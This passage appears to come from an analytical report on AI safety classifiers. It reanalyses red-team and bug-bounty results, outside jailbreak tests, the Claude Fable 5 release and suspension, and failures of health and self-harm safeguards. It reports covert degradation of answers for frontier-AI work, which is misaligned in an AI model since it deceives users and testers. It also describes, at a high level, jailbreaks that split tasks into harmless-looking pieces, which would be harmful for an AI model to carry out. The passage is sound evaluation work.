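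A public demonstration in February 2025 involved more people. Sharma and colleagues set eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The 339 people who passed at least one level spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak, presumably referring to this event, since the two-month programme had found none.

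The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Real attackers can only test an answer by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and patch the weaknesses they find. But a real attacker would have more than a week and wouldn't report the jailbreak afterwards.

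### Four designs and 21 vulnerabilities

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported red-team exercises on the older design, which used separate input and output classifiers, and on the three designs that replaced it.

Participants again faced eight questions. A *high-risk vulnerability* is a strategy that gets passing answers to more than five of them. Because the exercises differed in size, the paper compares the number of vulnerabilities per query:

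| Design | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

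The rates fall steadily down the table, and the paper presents the final system as the most robust of the four. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how uncertain that ranking is. It assumes that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is $\lambda$, the chance of finding two or fewer is

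$$\Pr(X \le 2) = e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)$$

The chance of finding two or fewer falls to 2.5% when $\lambda$ is 7.22, and the chance of finding two or more falls to 2.5% when $\lambda$ is 0.242. Dividing both values by 0.226 million queries gives an interval of about 1 to 32 per million for the exchange classifier. The older design's interval, 10 to 32 per million, falls almost entirely within that range.

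Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so we can compare the two designs directly. Together they had 15 vulnerabilities, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the designs were equally robust, we would expect the exchange classifier to have about 3.7 of the 15, and it would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. The data behind the claim that it halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities are therefore compatible with no improvement.

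Pooling the three newer designs, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives stronger evidence. If they were no more robust than the older design, a split at least this favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time. This moderately supports the idea that judging the whole exchange helps. It would be unwise to rely on it much, because we chose to pool the designs after seeing the results, and the cascade also used classifiers built on newer language models.

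The strongest claim for the final system is that nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that answered all eight questions at half detail. On the older design, participants found four in 695,000 queries. At that rate, the 198,000 queries against the final system would produce 1.14 on average, with about a 32% chance of none. The final system may well be much better than the older one, but a system that was no better could also have produced this result.

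### Were the exercises comparable?

These calculations treat every query as an independent trial, so their intervals understate the true uncertainty. The final system received 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds, and many of them were probably small variations on the same idea. Vulnerabilities can also cluster, since a participant who finds one way through can often find a similar one.

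The rules also changed between exercises. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic stopped charging queries against a participant's credits. People who can query for free may send more queries per idea, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the layer were no stronger. Other changes should have helped the attackers. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers, and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. It also replaced four of the eight target questions, which matters because questions vary in difficulty. In the 2025 study, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question and only four contained answers to the hardest.

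Finally, the layers guarded different models. Sharma and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because they found in their first study that the system's robustness depended more on the classifiers than on anything else. The results from the replayed prompts support their view. However, a more capable model may still be better at following a complicated disguised request. If so, the newer layers had the harder task, and their advantage is larger than the table shows.

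### How long a jailbreak takes

Red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks they found against the older design. The exchange classifier had only one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours. The average for the cascade was 33 hours, but this covers all high-risk vulnerabilities, not only universal jailbreaks. The final system's single vulnerability took 30 hours.

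Sharma and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This is weak evidence, because the minimum depends on how many vulnerabilities there are. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if all of them are equally hard.

Discovery times also leave out the hours spent by everybody who failed. Participants spent a total of 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which is about 58 times the 30 hours its discoverer reported. Thirty hours may be a fair estimate for a very good attacker, but somebody who hired red-teamers at random would probably have to pay for far more, and a novice might never succeed.

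Skilled attackers with better tools can do more than the bounty results suggest. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the cascade to answer every question about as fully as an unguarded model would. According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### What the attacker loses in accuracy

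A jailbreak that gets past the layer may also make the model worse at the task. Sharma and colleagues measured this with two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. They applied both to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but this fell to 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second.

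Random guessing would score 25%, and the model normally scores about 49 percentage points above that. The first attack cut this margin to 7 points and the second cut it to 24. An attacker who used the first method would have got past the layer, but the model would then have done little better than chance.

The loss of accuracy matters most to a novice, because an expert could catch some of the errors. If a plan depends on five answers, each as likely to be right as an answer on this test, the chance that all five are right is 22% without an attack, 0.35% under the first attack and 2.8% under the second.

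This loss is not a reliable safeguard. The two attacks differed by 17 points, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably develop others that preserve more of the model's ability. Findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI companies, support this conclusion. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reports that it found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and that the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

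### Tests by outsiders

AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which provides a check on developers' figures. Its report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

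The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an improvement "between model generations". The report doesn't name the two systems, and they may come from different companies. Much of the ratio also reflects a publicly known weakness that the first developer hadn't fixed. A constraint layer was only one possible cause, since AISI credits progress in the field to better safety training, real-time monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

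AISI found that the same model could take much longer to break for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of AISI puts the times at about 5 hours and 10 minutes respectively. The model is equally capable in both cases, so the gap must come from its safeguards or from the nature of the requests. A likely cause is a classifier layer that covers only biological misuse, since AISI notes that some monitoring models cover only one category. But developers may also train their models harder to refuse biological requests, and AISI suggests that categories with fewer legitimate uses are easier to defend.

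More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on GPQA explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Greater capability can even help the attacker, because the model may understand a language or code that a weaker monitor does not. This is a practical example of the gap in computing power that the theorems by Ball and colleagues rely on.

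A more recent test covers several companies at once. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested flagship models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. They broke published jailbreaks down into 67 components and recombined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. In this test, an attack counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. These are the results from July 2026:

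| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs are lower bounds. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random draws would miss all of them only 5% of the time, so working combinations must be rare or absent.

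The test compares whole systems, including each model's own training, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the constraint layers. Two companies had already deployed strong safeguards, which makes it hard to argue that they are technically infeasible. But one company's layer gives the public limited protection, because an attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can take the same question to Grok.

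The counts of universal attacks for the weaker models are probably too low, because the automated grader missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks when Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels. If it missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold. In biology the grader missed 33%, so at a uniform miss rate even an attack that never failed would average 67%. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten attacks on an earlier version of Grok did reach the threshold in biology. But Grok 4.5's score of zero in that domain may be partly due to the grader's misses.

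The two clean results have a different weakness, which is that Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They left out adaptive searches, which revise an attack in response to the target's answers, because these cost much more to run. They note that adaptive searches can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique of this kind that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore resist a large range of cheap attacks, but the $14,000 figure doesn't indicate what an adaptive search would cost.

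## Claude Fable 5: one model released with and without the layer

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with a constraint layer covering a few dangerous subjects, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners without the layer's cybersecurity checks. Both have the same weights, so any systematic difference between them must come from what surrounds the model. This comparison therefore isolates the layer's effect better than FAR.AI's leaderboard of whole systems. The months after the release also provide a rare record of a company repairing a layer already in use.

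### Hacking ability with and without the layer

The layer has the two-stage design described earlier, a probe followed by a classifier. It is triggered by requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and by attempts at *distillation*, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. As Anthropic explained at launch, the system then sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

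The protection therefore depends on how much weaker Opus 4.8 is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two releases gives scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on four tests of hacking ability. An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner does not allow.

| Test | Mythos 5, no layer | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
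| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards an exploit completed | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model gained some power to overwrite memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

When the layer catches a Fable user's request, the user gets roughly the performance in the right-hand column. That is a tenfold drop for turning a browser flaw into a working exploit, but hardly a drop for reproducing a known flaw. Fallback can only withhold what the fallback model can't do, and Opus 4.8 already reproduces known flaws well.

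Anthropic did not publish Fable's scores on these tests. It reasoned that the classifiers flag such tasks so consistently that Fable must perform like Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The flag usually came early, but Fable had already done some of the work by then. The tasks are also openly about exploitation, which makes them easy for a classifier to flag.

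Outside the subjects Anthropic built it for, the layer makes almost no difference, and written instructions to the model do far more. Anthropic sent both versions harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09% of them and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, to 96.94%. Adding the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its Claude.ai website raised Fable's figure to 98.51%. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable responded appropriately 58% of the time and Mythos 54%, each with a margin of error of 14 points. The standing instructions raised Fable's figure to 96%.

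### The safety margin

Cybersecurity is a hard subject for a classifier because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes:

- *Prohibited use* offers far more to attackers than to defenders. Ransomware is an example.
- *High-risk dual use* includes exploit development and penetration testing, in which a security firm breaks into a client's systems with permission.
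- *Low-risk dual use* includes finding flaws that other available tools can already find.
- *Benign use* includes debugging and reading security logs.

The layer is meant to block the first two classes and allow the last. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual use, although Anthropic does not consider that class very worrying. These blocks make up most of the safety margin. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made the margin much larger for Fable than in any earlier launch.

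The margin lets the layer block dangerous requests even when a jailbreak lowers their scores. Suppose a classifier scores a request for an exploit at 0.9 and a request to search for ordinary flaws at 0.4, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.45. With the threshold at 0.5, the disguised exploit request scores 0.45 and gets through. With the threshold at 0.3, the layer still blocks it, and the jailbreak only unlocks the search for flaws, which now scores −0.05. However, the lower threshold also blocks everyone who asks for such a search without disguising the request, because 0.4 is above 0.3.

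Anthropic uses the same picture to classify jailbreaks. A *minor* jailbreak gets into the safety margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it, without reaching the harmful core. A *narrow* harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* one unlocks a whole class of them.

### How often the fallback fired

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers refused. If every session had 20 exchanges and the safeguards triggered independently in each, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. In a service with a million sessions a day, the safeguards would trigger in up to 50,000 of them. Anthropic's head of product, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the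 company expected to block some benign requests at first.

An average over all users is a poor guide to any one user's experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected figures from independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents on long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

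Vals AI also published two scores for the science test GPQA Diamond. Fable got 93.18% and ranked second when answers supplied by Opus 4.8 were included, but got 55.56% and ranked 94th when each refusal counted as a failure. The gap means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions, so the layer must have intercepted at least that share of an ordinary science exam. A student using the app would hardly have noticed a drop in quality, because Opus 4.8 is very good at such exams.

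The fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps. Through the API, which most testers used, the default is a refusal with a category attached, and the developer has to request the fallback. In the coding tool Claude Code, the switch to the fallback model appeared only in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

The Batch concluded that these measures made it impossible to test Fable's capabilities directly. That is right for the blocked subjects, since outsiders had no access to Mythos 5. For everything else, publishing both scores, as Vals AI did, seems reasonable. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to submit its private test questions because Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days to help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

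### What the bounty tested

Anthropic also announced at launch that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The System Card gives details that weaken this claim. Nearly all of those hours went into a public competition that tested Opus 4.8 with a similar layer rather than Fable. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A private competition on Fable received only 2,000 submissions, none successful.

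In Anthropic's earlier exercises, red-teamers found universal jailbreaks in the older design, which used separate classifiers, at a rate that would produce an average of 0.58 in 100,000 attempts. At that rate, the chance of finding none would be 56% in 100,000 attempts and 99% in 2,000 submissions. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and one attempt may contain several queries. Still, a layer no better than the old one could easily have passed both competitions. Anthropic notes that participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

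AISI's red-teamers, who had better tools, got further during a short period of access to the launch version before release. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. In about two more days they extended it to tasks in which the model carries out several malicious steps, though they could not reliably get it to finish a long task. AISI warned that these results were interim and did not measure how Fable compares with other systems.

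Anthropic's automated attacker, which can rewind after a block, completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks using Opus 4.7, 57% using Opus 4.8 and 5% using Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually do, so Fable 5's low score is unlikely to be due to a lack of ability. This is probably the best pre-release evidence that the layer worked, although Anthropic ran the test itself and had also used automated attacks to train the classifiers.

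### The suspension

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government applied export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described the controls as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model (CNAS (2026)).

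The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic, they had found a way to prompt Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to CNAS, however, officials heard that researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" had jailbroken the model and could apparently extract information useful for cyberattacks. CNAS said the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and added that the problem's severity remained contested.

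In its defence, Anthropic reported that three weaker models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. If so, the Amazon researchers had obtained only what an attacker could get elsewhere.

This is a good argument about the outputs in the report, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the technique was. A method that gets Fable to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, and tests on easy flaws can't rule that out. The amount of help the weaker models had also matters. Finding a flaw is easier for a model that is shown the faulty code than for one that has to search for it, and Anthropic's announcement gives neither the prompts nor the number of attempts.

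The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) quotes "extraordinarily strong" as CAISI's description, but the wording comes from Anthropic's announcement.

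Anthropic is also the only source for the description of the Amazon report, the tests on weaker models and the 99% figure. The government may have lifted the order because officials accepted that the jailbreak was minor, or because they thought it serious but were satisfied by the repair. Some outsiders took Anthropic's side early on. Poireault's magazine, Infosecurity, ran a headline on 15 June about cybersecurity experts urging the US to lift the ban.

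### How to grade a jailbreak

Part of the dispute arose because the company and the government had no shared scale for severity. Soon after Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft of one, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- *Breadth* is the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
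- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is.

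By that rule, the Amazon jailbreak as Anthropic describes it would be level 0. The rule is defensible, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's options does little harm. But Anthropic was in a dispute about its own product, so it had an interest in a scale that gives so much weight to what other models can do.

The rule also makes severity change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. If competitors release similar models with layers that are equally easy to break, the rule also lets each company say that its own jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other.

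### Limits that users could not see

When one part of the launch layer detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it quietly made Fable's answers worse instead of using fallback. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company was worried about speeding up rivals that might not have comparable safeguards.

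Researchers found the passage in the System Card within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that safety talk is a cover for monopoly. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and replaced the hidden limits with the visible fallback it used for other subjects.

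The critics had a practical point as well as a moral one. A user who sees a notice can complain about a wrong block, and the operator can use the complaint to fix the classifier. Understanding AI reported that "What is protein?" soon stopped triggering a fallback. A user who gets a subtly worse answer has nothing to report, and an outside tester can't tell whether a model is weak or has been deliberately weakened. Visible blocks also help attackers, since Anthropic's automated attacker goes back and tries something else each time it is blocked. That drawback seems acceptable for a restriction that mostly affects honest researchers.

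### Repairing the layer after release

Anthropic built the new cyber classifier in less than three weeks, without retraining Fable, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives a figure for the benefit but none for the increase in false flags, so nobody outside the company can compare the two. If the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, as Anthropic says, the new classifier added little safety and inconvenienced programmers. Otherwise, the layer had a serious gap at launch.

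Anthropic had to narrow the biology classifier, by contrast. To release Fable sooner, it had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. On 7 August, it reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its own tests. Fable now handles most questions about symptoms and lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5.

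The 85% figure gives an idea of how imprecise the first version was. If the new classifier catches everything Anthropic still wants to block, at most 15% of the earlier fallbacks were for such requests, and the rest were for questions the company now considers fit for Fable. But a classifier can also produce fewer fallbacks by missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give a miss rate.

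Wrong blocks are easier to fix than misses. The operator can find wrong blocks by sampling its own blocks, and annoyed users will report more. A successful attacker has good reason not to report a miss, so the operator usually learns of one only if a friendly researcher finds it first. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report jailbreaks, and announced a team to monitor the reporting channels around the clock.

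### Verified access

Better classifiers can't resolve every case, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send exactly the same text. Anthropic writes that in high-risk dual use, whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The layer therefore needs information about the person, which verified-access programmes can supply.

Mythos 5 was itself first released through such a programme, Project Glasswing, which gives Anthropic's strongest models to organisations that defend critical software. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable. Although Mythos 5 has fewer output checks, it came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

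When Fable launched, Anthropic planned to offer it to biologists with the biology and chemistry checks removed and the cyber checks still in place. Its later Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards, and a similar programme covers cybersecurity. Customers can also benefit from the unguarded model indirectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5.1 scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. The customer gets the results but cannot ask the model for anything else.

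Verification creates risks of its own. A criminal who steals a verified account gets past the checks without a jailbreak, and small laboratories or independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than large companies.

### Why blocking one technique says little about the next

The 99% figure measures how well the new classifier recognises a technique that Anthropic had access to while training it. Even against that technique, the classifier offers less protection than the figure suggests if an attacker can keep trying. If each new variation had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 variations would give a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, the attempts would not be fully independent, and the service might ban the account first.

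The more important limitation is that the next attacker won't use the same technique. As Xin and colleagues found with OpenAI's moderation filter, a layer can lose most of its effect once attackers take it into account. The 99% figure would be the same whether Anthropic's repair made Fable much harder to break in general or closed only one route.

Testing before launch provides a rare estimate of how long an update delays an attacker. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, had a jailbreak that worked on an earlier version of the safeguards and used Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The firm took five days to adapt it to the launch version. The update therefore only delayed a skilled team, though five days may be enough for an operator that is watching for attacks to respond.

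Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September after a further round of repairs. The clearest gain from the summer's work was fewer wrong blocks. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5 and was about as hard for the automated attacker to break. The company had found no critical jailbreak for either model.

Comparing the versions is difficult because what the layer forbids also changed. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code and blocks the search only in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. When the security company Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and write inputs that demonstrated them, Anthropic did not count this as a failure, because its policy now permits it. That behaviour looks a lot like what the Amazon researchers reported in June. Anthropic may well have been right to permit it, but a layer will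 appear more robust whenever its operator stops counting something as a break.

Trajectory Labs also tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's review found that 10 of them split a task into pieces that were each defensive or educational. The requests never revealed the target or the overall aim to Fable. Six of the 10 produced no working exploit. In the other four, a weaker model supplied the critical steps, in most cases by assembling the exploit from Fable's harmless-looking material. This is the attack that Glukhov and colleagues described in theory. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well alone, but it doesn't report testing this. A classifier trained to recognise the Amazon technique would not help, since none of the individual requests broke a rule.

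To measure how well the repaired layer resists new techniques, an operator would need to have people who did not work on the repair try to bypass it, and record how long they take to find a new way to do so. Repeating the test on the old version, with equally skilled people and the same list of forbidden outputs, would show how much the repair improved resistance.

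## Health and self-harm advice in deployed services

The people who attacked Claude Fable 5 knew about the layer and were trying to get past it, but someone who looks up a blood test or tells a chatbot about feeling suicidal usually isn't. Most public evidence about such users comes from journalists, court filings and operators' own studies, and it rarely shows what the layer did.

### Two questions about liver tests

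Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found that some of these summaries gave false or misleading health information. In *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, Gregory (2026) reports that experts called one summary, about liver function tests, "dangerous" and "alarming". According to TechBriefly (2026), it listed normal ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so readers could have mistaken abnormal results for healthy ones.

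Google then removed the summaries for two questions, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Two days after the Guardian's report, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced a summary. But according to Android Authority, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, warned that "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test) still brought up the same incorrect summaries. TechBriefly says such variants "initially" produced summaries, so these may have disappeared soon afterwards too.

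Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google told the Guardian it doesn't comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* adds that Google says it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

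The mechanism is not public, and several would fit these facts. Google may have put the two questions on a blocklist and added the variants later, or it may have adjusted a classifier for medical questions between one check and the next. A summary can also be missing by chance, because Google doesn't show one for every search. We can conclude only that, for a time, the removal covered particular queries and not the whole subject. This is different from a label flip, because nobody outside Google knows whether a guard model judged either wording.

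A block on exact queries protects only the people who type those words. Suppose 1,000 people a day look up normal ranges for liver tests and 600 of them use one of the two blocked queries. The other 400 still get the faulty summary.

A check on the answer would avoid this problem. These summaries gave a range without the facts it depends on, so a rule could withhold any summary that gives a normal range for a liver test without mentioning age and sex, whatever the user typed. Somebody would still have to discover the fault first, as the journalists did here. The rule would also block some acceptable summaries, but this would do little harm because the user would still have the ordinary search results.

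### Flags without action: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that OpenAI's systems had found 377 messages with self-harm content. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the parents' claim that the company could identify and stop dangerous conversations but never stopped any of Adam's.

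The family's *First Amended Complaint*, which is one side's account, alleges that 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50% for self-harm and 23 scored above 90%. It also alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

If these figures are right, the failure would lie in the step after detection, where an operator decides what a flag should trigger. The choice of threshold wouldn't explain what happened, because even a layer that acted only on scores above 90% would have acted 23 times.

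The complaint presents the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made in real time, but the passage listing them doesn't explain how the family's lawyers obtained them. It also attributes one score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can run on any text, so the lawyers may have run the messages through it after Adam's death. If so, the scores show that OpenAI had a classifier capable of detecting the danger, but not that anything flagged the messages at the time.

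Ending such conversations, as the parents argue OpenAI should have done, isn't obviously the right response to every flag. Cutting off a person in crisis removes whatever support the conversation was providing, and a classifier that reacts to the topic of suicide will also flag people who describe getting better. The layer should block answers that help with or encourage suicide. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. A layer could have blocked those answers and kept the conversation open, with a message urging him to contact a crisis line or someone he trusted.

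OpenAI's policy may also have allowed the answers through. According to the complaint, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content until May 2024, when new instructions told it not to encourage self-harm but also not to "change or quit the conversation". The complaint also says that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care". A better classifier would have made little difference if OpenAI had no rule requiring the system to block flagged content.

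Another allegation does concern detection. The last photograph Adam uploaded showed his preparations, and the complaint says it scored 0% for self-harm. ChatGPT's written reply, as the complaint quotes it, showed that the model had interpreted the picture correctly. An exchange classifier would have had access to the image, that reply and the preceding messages.

A record of earlier flags could also have helped, much as a record of earlier doses helps a dose check. If the system had alerted a human reviewer whenever a user's messages drew ten flags in a week, the alert would have come by April at the latest, whatever the photograph scored, because flags rose from three a week to more than 20. The same rule would pick out novelists and crisis-line volunteers, so it would suit human review far better than automatic blocking, though human review would mean that strangers read some very private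 conversations.

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI argued that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts and other risk factors had begun several years before he first used it.

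The two sides partly agree. The complaint itself says that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and then went on answering, and a system can give more than 100 such referrals while also letting hundreds of flagged messages through. Part of the dispute is therefore whether a referral is enough when the same conversation also provides harmful information. The court could also decide the case on causation, without ruling on whether the safeguards were adequate.

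The case has since become part of a larger proceeding. *Order Re* (2026), a ruling on a petition to coordinate the ChatGPT product liability cases, lists Raine among them. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for 12 lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits.

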